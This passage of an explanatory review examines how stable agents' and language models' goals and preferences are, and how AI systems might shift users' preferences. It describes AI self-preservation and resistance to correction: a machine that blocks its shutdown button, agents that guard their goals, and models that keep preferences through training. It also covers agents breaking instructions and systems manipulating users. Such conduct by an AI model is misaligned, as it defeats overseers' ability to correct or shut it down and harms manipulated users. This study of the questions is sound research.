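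The parcel machine shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose pressing the button replaces the machine's function at the end of today, so that the machine would sort nothing tomorrow, and the operator will press it with probability 0.5. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, and blocking it is worth 1.6, so the machine blocks it. If the machine also loses 0.5 whenever it interferes with the button, blocking is worth only 1.1, and the machine leaves the button alone. But if the operator is certain to press, leaving the button alone is worth only 0.8, and the machine blocks it again. The penalty has to exceed 0.8 to prevent blocking however likely the operator is to press, and the designers have to define interference broadly enough that the machine can't block the button without incurring the penalty.

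Thorstad raises a more general doubt. The usual argument considers one goal at a time, but an agent may have many, possibly including respect for people's preferences. He is writing about self-preservation, and argues that even if survival would help an agent achieve one goal, it may not serve its goals as a whole. The same applies to goal preservation. An agent that wants paperclips but gives more weight to its owners' wishes will let them change what it makes. Thorstad concludes that the argument needs assumptions about which goals an agent has and how it weighs them, and that its defenders have yet to support those assumptions. This is a fair criticism of the argument as a forecast, although an agent with such a mixture of goals would still have a reason to stop an outsider from removing its respect for its owners.

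Designers could also try to build an agent that learns its goal from people. Everitt and colleagues warn that this can go wrong if learning changes the utility function itself. Suppose a household robot's utility function is "serve tea" but will change to "serve coffee" once the robot notices that the family prefers coffee. The change is a loss according to the current function, so a realistic robot would switch off its own learning.

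In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed a different kind of agent, which has a pool of possible utility functions and gives each a probability based on what it has observed. If the robot's lasting goal is to serve whatever the family prefers, and it thinks today that this is probably tea, then learning that they prefer coffee changes only its beliefs. It has no more reason to avoid this discovery than the woman with the piano lessons had to avoid her friend's report. The robot would still resist changes to the rule it uses to infer the family's preferences from what they say and do. If the designers got that rule wrong, they would face the original problem again.

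## How stable the preferences and goals of language models are

Unlike the agents in the last section, language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude don't have utility functions written into their programs. Their developers train a network of numerical weights to predict text, then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant, without ever writing down a ranking of outcomes. If such a model has preferences, researchers have to infer them from its choices and run experiments to find out how long they last.

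"Stability" covers four different measurements. An experimenter can reword a question and see whether the model's answer changes, or set the model a long task and see whether it keeps to its goal. Developers can also train a model further, or replace it with a new version, and compare the choices before and after. Only the last two involve a change in the weights, and so in the function the model computes. Natangelo (2025) points out in *The Narrative Continuity Test* that users cannot alter the weights during a conversation, and that each reply requires sending the model the whole conversation again. If a model's answers shift during a conversation, it is therefore applying a fixed function to a growing record, much as a person with a habit applies a fixed utility function to a growing history of consumption.

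### A utility function fitted to a model's choices

In the 2025 conference paper *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested 23 models, most of them from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two of these at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question 20 times, ten times with the options in each order, so that a tendency to choose the first option would cancel out.

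The share of answers in favour of an outcome estimates the probability that the model chooses it. To get from these probabilities to a utility function, Mazeika and colleagues assume that the utility of an outcome x varies from one occasion to the next around a mean µ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [µ(x) − µ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a kayak has a mean of 1, a coffee mug has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the kayak with probability Φ(1), or about 84 per cent of the time. A computer adjusts the 1,000 means and variances until they fit the answers on 8,965 pairs as closely as possible. The test is whether they also predict the model's choices on pairs left out of the fitting.

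The fitted utilities predicted 92.0 per cent of these choices for GPT-4o, compared with 50.3 per cent for a program that answers at random. In the largest models, fewer than one in a hundred triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the stamp collector's. The fit also improved with capability, with a correlation of 0.76 between fit and scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style test.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. One ranking does describe most of a large model's choices. However, many of the comparisons are easy, and a model that had only absorbed the ranking implied by most human writing would also put the kayak above the asteroid. Free answers are better evidence because the model is not choosing between two given options. When the researchers asked questions such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum, the largest models gave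 the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The ranking therefore predicts some behaviour outside the questionnaire, but its predictions are wrong for a large minority of questions.

### Rewording the question

Mazeika and colleagues repeated the questionnaire with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasings, and with different option labels. The utilities from the different versions of the questionnaire correlated strongly.

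Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about models of the same generation. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They varied whether the possible answers were listed in ascending or descending order, and whether the model had to reply with a number or with the words of the answer. These changes often moved the average answer by more than the standard deviation between the answers of people in different countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

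In a second experiment, Khan and colleagues had a model rewrite job applicants' cover letters into 600 pairs, with the two letters in each pair expressing opposite cultural values, and then tested which applicant models favoured. Some preferences were much steadier than others. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before rating the letters barely changed its preference between letters that accepted hierarchy and letters that did not (effect size 0.015). The same request had an effect of 0.77 on its preference between long-term and short-term orientation, the largest effect among the six cultural dimensions.

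In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues re-examined a result from Mazeika and colleagues, who had calculated from GPT-4o's forced choices that it would give up roughly ten lives in the United States to save one in Japan. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that answer for every pair.

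Both sets of results can be right, because Mazeika and colleagues varied the wording of the question but always made the model choose. Their correlations also include outcomes as far apart as an asteroid and a kayak, so they could stay high even if many choices between similarly ranked outcomes changed.

It is harder to say whether to believe GPT-4o's forced choices about human lives or its neutral answer. Mazeika and colleagues found that a model with no clear preference tends to give the same letter whatever the order of the options ("A" for GPT-4o, "B" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet), which they count as a tie by averaging over both orders. If GPT-4o were indifferent between countries, its forced choices should therefore have come out even. They did not, so something in the model favors some countries over others. But a slight preference that appears only when the model has to choose is weak evidence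 that it would trade ten lives for one. The neutral answer, in turn, may be just a polite reply that the model learned in training.

Like language models, people show gaps between what they say and what they do. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) relates the findings on models to long-running psychological research on this gap, and cites experiments in which about half the participants made choices that standard theories of rational preference rule out. For both people and models, we can find out which answer matters by watching choices that have consequences.

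### Discounting in language models

Experimenters measure a language model's discounting as they measure a person's, by offering it rewards with different delays. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) leaves open whether the discount functions that describe people also describe AI agents, and calls for testing whether a fitted function stays the same across contexts.

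Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 paid 1 to 60 months later. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that sum was $2,000, the discount weight for the delay was 0.5. GPT-4o's weights lay close to a hyperbola and far from any exponential curve. The hyperbola tended to fit more capable models better, with a correlation of −0.58 between capability and fitting error. These results exclude models whose answers did not form a consistent curve.

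Mazeika and colleagues infer that the more capable models give considerable weight to the future, but the shape of the discount curve cannot show this. A hyperbolic discounter with weights 1/(1 + t), where t is in months, gives a reward five years away a weight of about 0.016, while an exponential discounter whose weights fall by 1 per cent a month gives it about 0.55.

The shape of the discount curve does affect whether a model would keep to its plans. Some of Halevy's students kept to their plans even though their answers were not stationary, because their rule of judgement changed between dates. A language model's rule cannot change while its weights stay the same. If a question mentions only delays, the model will give each answer with the same probability in June as in January, so it is time invariant. By Halevy's proposition, a model with a hyperbolic curve would then reverse some of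 its plans, as Miller and Yampolskiy's agent did. This was rare among Halevy's students but may be normal for a language model.

Mazeika and colleagues did not test this prediction, which depends on two assumptions. The first is that the curve, which they measured only against an immediate payment, also describes choices between two delayed payments. The second is that nothing else affects the model's choice. If the conversation includes an earlier plan, for example, the model may follow that plan.

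A model's measured discounting also depends on whom it is choosing for. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's choices change between a prompt that stresses the future and one that stresses the present. DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, two reasoning models that work through a problem in writing before answering, chose later rewards when the prompt told them to look ahead. They adjusted only partly to the identity or location of the person they were advising. When choosing for themselves as AI systems, they tended to prefer later rewards.

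A model's discount curve therefore applies to one role and one way of asking the question. It's also unclear what a preference about money means for a program that can't spend any. GPT-4o's hyperbolic discount curve may describe how it expects people to answer.

### Keeping to a goal over a long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave models a goal for a long task, managing a simulated investment fund. The system prompt (the instructions at the start of the conversation) set the goal, which was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund or, in other runs, to maximise profits. Each step covered one quarter of trading. News articles and emails from investors contained arguments for the opposite goal, but no orders to adopt it.

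Their main measure of drift is the difference between two runs, one without pressure and one with it. If a model puts 80 per cent of its budget into the right companies without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure, its drift is 0.2. They ran each test 20 times with four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

When the system prompt only stated the goal, all four models drifted over 30 quarters. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal and from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from the profit goal. But when the prompt added that this was the model's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other, most of the drift disappeared. This makes it doubtful that the models had abandoned their goal under the first prompt. They may have taken the investors' emails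 as evidence of what their employer wanted, in which case only their beliefs had changed.

A harder test required the models to pursue profits for a time and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this even after 64 quarters of pursuing profits, a history of more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In 240 runs, it never made a new investment that conflicted with the emissions goal, though it sometimes kept shares it should have sold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the goal after 16 quarters. In general, the models were more likely to keep an old investment that conflicted with the goal than to make a new one.

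To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Most of the drift went away, so distance from the instructions explains little of it. This fits with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o's and GPT-4o mini's preferences between outcomes changed little when the questions came after long extracts of computer code and bug reports. But when Arike and colleagues kept the messages to the model and replaced its own earlier replies with meaningless strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that the models were copying patterns from their own record. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

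The paper follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which it is reasonable to describe a system as having goals if doing so helps predict what it does. It makes no claims about what goes on inside the models. When each model was asked at the end of a run to state its goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a wrong one, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of the hardest runs. GPT-4o mini's drift therefore wasn't only clumsy trading, but its answers could have just continued the pattern in its record, so they add little evidence about an underlying goal.

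Newer models do much better at the original test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) ran it ten times on each of five models from 2025: GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted from the profit goal over 30 quarters. The prompt was more explicit than the one Arike and colleagues used, but GPT-4o mini still drifted under it, so the wording cannot explain all of the improvement.

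Menon and colleagues also rewrote the system prompt partway through, changing the goal from profits to emissions without announcing it. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old one. Keeping the old goal resembles the goal preservation that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, but the standard version of Claude may simply have failed to notice the change, since the version that reasons before it acts usually switched. Menon and colleagues do not rule out that the standard version chose to ignore the change.

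Drift can also come from values that a model already holds. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve tasks in a row and a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. One instruction was to share customers' records without anonymising them, under an authorised agreement. They planted comments in the code opposing the instruction, escalating from colleagues' tips to notices that outside auditors had found a serious breach. They tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, with ten runs for each condition.

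GPT-5 mini followed the instruction about customers' records when the code had no such comments, but broke it almost every time when the comments were present. In another set of tasks, it was instructed to skip a security check to save time. It obeyed at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the instruction in every run. GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 seldom broke instructions to protect privacy or security in response to comments promoting speed or usefulness, but Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes gave up privacy in response to comments that anonymous data was less useful.

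Saebo and colleagues conclude that models drift more readily towards values they hold strongly. If so, the drift shows that a learned value is stable and stronger than the instruction. Beliefs could again be part of the explanation, since a human programmer who read that the company's lawyers had forbidden a practice might also decide that the old instruction was out of date. Saebo and colleagues point out that someone with access to the code could exploit this tendency by inventing a security problem.

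GPT-5 mini showed no drift as a fund manager and complete drift in one of the programming tasks, so a single number can't describe how firmly it keeps to a goal. Drift depends on what the goal is, who argues against it and whether the argument appeals to a value the model has learned.

### Further training

Developers can change a model's ranking of outcomes with fairly little training. Mazeika and colleagues tried to give Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, the preferences of a citizens' assembly. To simulate the assembly, they had a larger model play six citizens for each question, with profiles drawn from US census data. Each citizen voted for one of two outcomes. They then trained Llama on about 10,000 of these questions to match its answer probabilities to the votes, while penalising changes in its internal activity on other text.

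Training raised Llama's agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent on the 2,550 test questions. These questions paired outcomes from the same set of 373 that the training used, and each outcome had appeared in about 55 training questions on average. The result therefore shows that training can install a new ranking of familiar outcomes, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would judge unfamiliar ones. Mazeika and colleagues also report that Llama's political leaning became visibly weaker, which they take as a sign that the change had spread. In free answers, Llama named its highest-ranked option 30.0 per cent of the time, down from 36.6 per cent before training, so the ranking guided only a minority of these answers both before and after.

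Llama could not influence whether the training took place. To find out how models rate changes to their preferences, Mazeika and colleagues included, among the outcomes each model compared, futures in which its preference between two outcomes had reversed. More capable models tended to rate a reversal lower if it overturned a stronger preference, and the correlation between capability and acceptance of such changes was −0.64. An agent that judges changes to itself by its present goals would answer similarly. But these are answers to a questionnaire, and Mazeika and colleagues say they do not show present models actively resisting change.

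Some models have acted to keep their existing preferences through training (Greenblatt et al., 2024, cited in Arike et al.). However, Sheshadri et al. (2025) looked for the same behaviour in 25 models and found it in only five.

### From one version to the next

A new version of a model has new weights, so it may not rank outcomes as the old one did. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities, even when different companies made them. They suggest this is because the companies train on much of the same text. If so, replacing one capable model with another may leave most of the ranking unchanged. They compared every pair of models, including a few successive releases such as Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, but did not analyse the successive releases separately. Some traits they measured also changed with capability, including the shape of the discount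 curve and the models' attitude to having their preferences reversed.

Comparisons between versions also mix up preferences with skill. *EconEvals* (2025) tests models on economic tasks, including matching workers with jobs by learning from failed proposals. At the hardest level, GPT-4o scored 3.2 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 90.5. A later model that sticks to its investment goal may just be better than an earlier one at working out which trades the goal requires, rather than more attached to the goal.

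In Menon and colleagues' main experiment, one model took over a task from another partway through. GPT-4o mini managed the fund for 30 quarters, during which it drifted from its profit goal, and a newer model then received the whole record and managed the fund for ten more. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted when they started from the beginning, continued GPT-4o mini's drift. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally identified the right goal but had difficulty returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the profit goal.

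After the first model had pursued a temporary goal for 32 quarters and continued for ten more when it should have switched back, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old shares, even though they were instructed to use the whole budget. Generally obeying the system prompt did not protect a model from drift. In a separate test, where a user's message contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more reliably than any model except the two from OpenAI, yet it was among the models that inherited the drift.

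The handover under pressure used the record of a single GPT-4o mini run, and in a preliminary version set in a hospital emergency room, the effect of an inherited record depended heavily on the setting. Still, the experiment separates two things that a long-running agent carries forward, its weights and its record. A company that installs a new model in the middle of a task replaces only the weights, so the new model starts from what the old one did and may continue its mistakes.

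## Serving people whose preferences change or conflict

An AI system that never drifted from its user's original goal could still serve her badly, because she might change her mind. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and order her fast food. If the assistant refuses, it treats her first instruction as binding, as Ulysses' crew treated his. If it orders the food, it follows her current preference.

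Parfit's nobleman left his wife with much the same decision, but Alice's assistant also affects what she comes to want. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn that calming her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then eat badly and feel content, an outcome that might have horrified her when she gave the first instruction.

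### A reward function that the AI can change

Developers usually represent a person's preferences by a single reward function, which assigns a number to each thing the system might do. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of functions, one for each "cognitive state" θ that the person could be in. This state covers everything that affects how she rates the system's behaviour, including her values, beliefs and moods, because current methods of learning rewards from people do not separate these. They call the model a dynamic reward Markov decision process. Each step goes as follows:

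1. The world is in state s and the person is in state θ. The system chooses an action a.
2. The world and the person move to new states s′ and θ′ with probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so the action can change the person as well as the world.
3. In state θ, the person rates the step at R_θ(s, a, s′). In another state, she might rate the same step differently.

To add up the ratings over time, a designer has to decide which θ rates each step. Take Bob, to whom a recommender system can show conspiracy theories. If it shows them one day, he is a conspiracy theorist the next day. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. He rates the two actions like this:

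| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

In his natural state, Bob would not want to see conspiracy theories even if he became a conspiracy theorist, but as a conspiracy theorist he would want to see them even if he stopped being one.

The next table compares four objectives for a system that runs for three days. The middle columns give the totals for two plans if Bob starts in his natural state, and the last column gives the best plan if he starts as a conspiracy theorist.

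| Preferences that rate each day | Never show | Show every day | Best plan for a Bob who starts as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those Bob has at the start | 30 | −300 | Show every day |
| Those he has on that day | 30 | 100 | Show every day |
| Those he has at the end | 30 | 300 | Show every day |
| Those he would have had on that day without the system | 30 | −300 | Show on the first day only |

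Two of these objectives reward the system for manipulating Bob. If each day is scored by the preferences he holds that day, converting him lowers the first day's score by 110 (from 10 to −100) and raises each later day's score by 90, so the total is higher if the system runs for at least three days. If every day is scored by his final preferences, converting him raises the total even if the system runs for a single day, because his original objection no longer counts.

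Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of the result for current preferences. It covers cases without randomness in which a person has two possible states and cannot return from the second to the first. If her long-run average rating could be higher in the second state than it could ever be in the first, a system that plans far enough ahead will move her to the second. The size of the initial loss makes no difference, because the higher average eventually outweighs it.

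The argument works only if both Bobs' ratings are on the same scale. If the conspiracy theorist's ratings were 10 and −10 instead of 100 and −100, three days of theories would total −80, and converting Bob would never be worthwhile, however long the system ran. Pettigrew's weighted average of past and future selves has the same weakness. A system that learned each Bob's ratings separately would have no obvious way to put them on one scale, and either Bob might exaggerate his ratings to get his way.

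### Reward lock-in

Relying on Bob's initial preferences protects him only if he starts in his natural state. If the system learned his preferences while he was a conspiracy theorist, its best plan is to keep him one. If he lost interest by chance, it would convert him back, whatever he then wanted. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. The system entrenches the behaviour a person approved of when it learned her preferences, even if she later has good reason to change her mind. Unlike society-wide lock-in, this can happen to a single person.

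Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will still want conspiracy theories when it asks.

The objective also does not always preserve the preferences it starts from. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Once he is a poet, he hates it and rates each further step at −10. An assistant that follows his initial preferences pushes him into poetry, which changes his preferences, and then keeps him there despite the change. Using the preferences he would have had without the assistant leads to the same outcome, because Derek would still have wanted to be a poet if left alone.

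Under simplifying assumptions, several existing methods resemble these objectives. A recommender system that learns from clicks maximises the ratings people give at each moment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare a language model's finished answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind the raters prefer. Carroll and colleagues liken RLHF to the objective based on final preferences because the judgement comes at the end, and they suggest that this may be why models flatter their raters. But people rarely change their values while comparing two answers, so the analogy explains flattery better than it explains conversions like Bob's.

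### Safer objectives and their cost

A designer could try to prevent manipulation by making the system look only one step ahead. It would then leave the natural Bob alone, since showing him the theories today is worth −100. However, it would keep showing them to a Bob who was already a conspiracy theorist, and a short horizon can leave out delayed harm. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, clickbait gets a better response today but makes users trust the recommendations less. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

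The designer could also require the system to let a person's preferences develop as they would have without it. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the best plan that meets this condition is to do nothing.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal permits influence as long as every version of the person rates the system's behaviour at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass this test, the system picks one that no alternative could improve on for one version without being worse for another. An educational program could pass if students at every stage were glad of what it did. In Bob's case only inaction passes, because the natural Bob objects to any day of conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues regard this caution as the method's main drawback, but add that if only inaction passes, developers should consider whether to build the system at all.

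Inaction is not always the best choice. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and a personal-trainer program can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's ratings are the same, but many people who would side with the natural Bob would also side with the energetic Diana. If they are right about both, no rule based only on the ratings can treat both people correctly.

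This proves that the ratings leave something out, but more information might supply it. The program could ask Diana in a calm moment whether she wants nudges when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues accept that their model can only indirectly express preferences about being influenced. Still, Diana's answer would also be a judgement made at one time, and she could take it back when the nudge came. Alice gave her assistant this kind of instruction and then withdrew it.

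### Moral change or noise

A system has to detect a change in someone's preferences before it can respond to it. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people the same moral questions repeatedly over up to two weeks. In each question, participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They saw eight features of each patient, such as the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add and any past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six comparisons came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled to keep people from remembering them. The results cover 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

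When participants answered the same question repeatedly, an average of between 6 and 20 per cent of their answers differed from the one they gave most often. Their answers were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly split. Participants who considered many features were less consistent than those who considered few.

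These figures alone do not show that anyone's moral views changed. Someone who finds a case nearly balanced might choose the first patient 85 per cent of the time and the second 15 per cent of the time, with the same odds today and in ten years. The repeated questions came up twice in each session, so disagreement within a session gives an estimate of this noise. A change of view should produce more disagreement between sessions than within them.

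Keswani and colleagues looked for deeper change by fitting a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. They then measured how often the models from two sessions agreed on 10,000 random pairs of patients, correcting for chance. Agreement tended to fall as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). A model based on 60 noisy answers is unreliable, which may partly explain why people with unsteady answers also tended to have unsteady models (a correlation of 0.65).

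Whatever its cause, the instability made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median on both measures and trained neural networks on each person's own answers. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unsteady on both measures than for the 147 who were steady on both. For the unsteady group, a network trained on one session also tended to make more errors as time passed, in three of the four sessions they tested.

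Some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have taken a shortcut because they were tired, in which case an AI system should follow their earlier answers. Or practice may have helped them work out what mattered to them, in which case the system should follow their later answers. Their choices fit both explanations. Strack and Taubinsky found a similar ambiguity when people revise their plans.

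Technical fixes still depend on whether people's views have changed. Giving more weight to recent choices makes sense if they have, and treating inconsistent answers as errors makes sense if they haven't. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices. This should help, although participants who took a shortcut because they were tired may well give a more respectable reason. The participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions over a few days, so the study cannot show how moral views change over years.

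### Following the standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a general-purpose assistant should not take a person's preferences as its target at all. If her preferences change only because she learns something, the assistant can aim for what she would want if she were better informed. But someone like Blandine, who lost interest in joining a band and took up physics, may not be better informed than before. In that case, the assistant can't favor her new preferences over her old ones on the grounds that they are better informed.

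Instead, they propose that developers train an assistant to meet the standards people would agree on for a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. When she faces a hard choice, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is better. It recognises that her values can take priority over her immediate requests, and it lets those values develop through exploration and reflection, without manipulating or restricting them. It may also refuse to help her harm others.

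Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that RLHF already works partly in this way. The people who rate a model's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they personally want it.

They also describe a motive for manipulation that exists even if the person's values never change. Suppose an assistant gets a reward of 8 for fulfilling an easy request and 5 for a hard one, and maximises its total reward. It would gain by persuading the user to make easier requests. They suggest giving the assistant preferences only between different ways of fulfilling the same sequence of requests, so that it would have no reason to steer the user towards a different sequence. They say it remains unclear how to build this into systems at scale.

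The ideal of a good assistant rules out, for example, soothing Alice so that she stops caring about her health, but it gives less guidance when she asks for fast food. She presumably values her health, which is a reason to refuse, but the assistant should also let her values change, and she may have decided that she would rather enjoy her meals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the exact standards for society to settle, and acknowledge that legitimate changes in a person's values are hard to separate from illegitimate ones.

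### Limits on how far a system may change someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems cannot avoid influencing what people want. They cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing the information people saw shifted the emotions they expressed. They therefore propose limiting a system's influence instead of forbidding it.

In their model, a person has several layers of preference: immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values. The system tries to improve an estimate of her well-being over the whole course of their interaction, subject to constraints on how it may change her. One constraint, inner coherence, limits the conflict between the layers:

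D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … + γᵀD_T ≤ ε.

Here Dₜ measures how strongly the layers disagree about what to do at time t, γ is a discount factor of at most 1, and ε is the most conflict the designers will tolerate. Another constraint, reflective endorsement, limits how much the person may regret what has happened, judging by her preferences at time T.

Alice and Bob could both be harmed under these two constraints. An assistant can reduce Alice's inner conflict by helping her eat well or by talking her out of caring about it, and the sum falls either way. Kanwal and Tran intend practical goals to give way to deeper commitments, but the formula measures only how much they disagree. Once converted, Bob is likely to endorse the way he was converted because he will judge it by his new preferences, which is also why the objective based on final preferences rewarded his conversion.

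Their framework also limits manipulation and requires that changes in people's values rest on sound beliefs. The belief requirement would protect Bob if the conspiracy theories are false, but it might not protect Alice if her assistant calmed her without telling her anything untrue. Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a starting point. They criticise Carroll and colleagues' test because inaction always passes it. Their own framework allows a system to do more, but someone must first decide how to measure each kind of influence and how much of it to accept.

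### Two people who never change their minds

A group can abandon a plan even if none of its members changes their mind. Families that save together, business partners, and countries with a shared fund all face this problem. In 2014 and 2015, the economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv argued that a group whose members discount the future at different rates must be time inconsistent unless one member dictates its choices. *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (Millner and Heal, 2018) traces the result to an earlier theorem by Tjalling Koopmans. Under that theorem, a group that adds up satisfactions over time and has stationary preferences must use a single discount factor, so it cannot reflect two different ones.

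Suppose Ann has a discount factor of 0.9 per period and Ben has one of 0.5. Any payment to their household benefits both equally, and the household averages their valuations. It therefore gives a payment t periods away the weight (0.9ᵗ + 0.5ᵗ)/2, which is 1, 0.7, 0.53 and about 0.43 for t = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The first period of delay reduces the weight by 30 per cent, the second by 24 per cent and the third by 19 per cent. The household's discount rate falls with delay, as a hyperbolic discounter's does, although Ann and Ben both discount geometrically.

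At date 0, they can plan to take 10 at date 1 or 13.7 at date 2.

| Valuation | 10 at date 1 | 13.7 at date 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, at date 0 | 9.00 | 11.10 |
| Ben, at date 0 | 5.00 | 3.43 |
| Household, at date 0 | 7.00 | 7.26 |
| Ann, at date 1 | 10.00 | 12.33 |
| Ben, at date 1 | 10.00 | 6.85 |
| Household, at date 1, with equal weights again | 10.00 | 9.59 |

At both dates, Ann wants to wait and Ben wants to take the 10. The household plans to wait but then takes the 10. At date 0, Ann gains 2.10 from waiting and Ben loses 1.58. One period later, Ben's loss doubles to 3.15 because his discount factor is a half, while Ann's gain rises by only a ninth, to 2.33.

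Millner and Heal reply that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency also assumes time invariance (the same rule at every date). Halevy's proposition implies that a group whose preferences are not stationary can keep consistency or invariance, but not both. To keep consistency, it has to change its members' weights over time. Let wᵢ(t) be member i's weight at date t, βᵢ that member's discount factor, and Vᵢ the value that member i, judging at date t+1, gives to everything from then on.

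1. At date t, the group values everything from date t+1 onwards at the sum of wᵢ(t)·βᵢ·Vᵢ over its members.
2. At date t+1, it values the same things at the sum of wᵢ(t+1)·Vᵢ.
3. The two sums rank every plan in the same way only if the weights wᵢ(t+1) are proportional to wᵢ(t)·βᵢ.

The group must therefore multiply each member's weight by that member's own discount factor each period, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. This is Lattimore and Hutter's condition for a single agent, applied to a group. Ann and Ben start at 0.5 each. After one period their weights are 0.45 and 0.25, which rescale to about 0.64 and 0.36. With these weights, the household at date 1 values the 13.7 at 10.37 and waits for it as planned.

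But Ann's share of the weight keeps growing, to 95 per cent after five periods and 99.7 per cent after ten, when Ben's wishes barely affect the household's choices.

Whether this treats Ben unfairly depends on how we understand his welfare. If his welfare at each date consists only of what lies ahead, he steadily loses influence over the household's choices. But Millner and Heal show that the household would make the same choices if it gave both members equal weight throughout and measured each one's welfare over a whole lifetime, as seen from date 0. On this view Ben has lost nothing, because he cared mostly about the early periods and the household fully counted his interests in them. Both accounts imply the same preferences over future plans, so nobody could tell from Ben's choices which is correct.

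Millner and Heal find time invariance hard to justify for a group whose members stay the same, but more plausible as a description of decisions by successive generations. They also criticise an empirical test by Adams and colleagues (2014), which counts a household as consistent only if its members share one discount factor and their weights never change. Ann and Ben would fail this test even if they kept to every plan.

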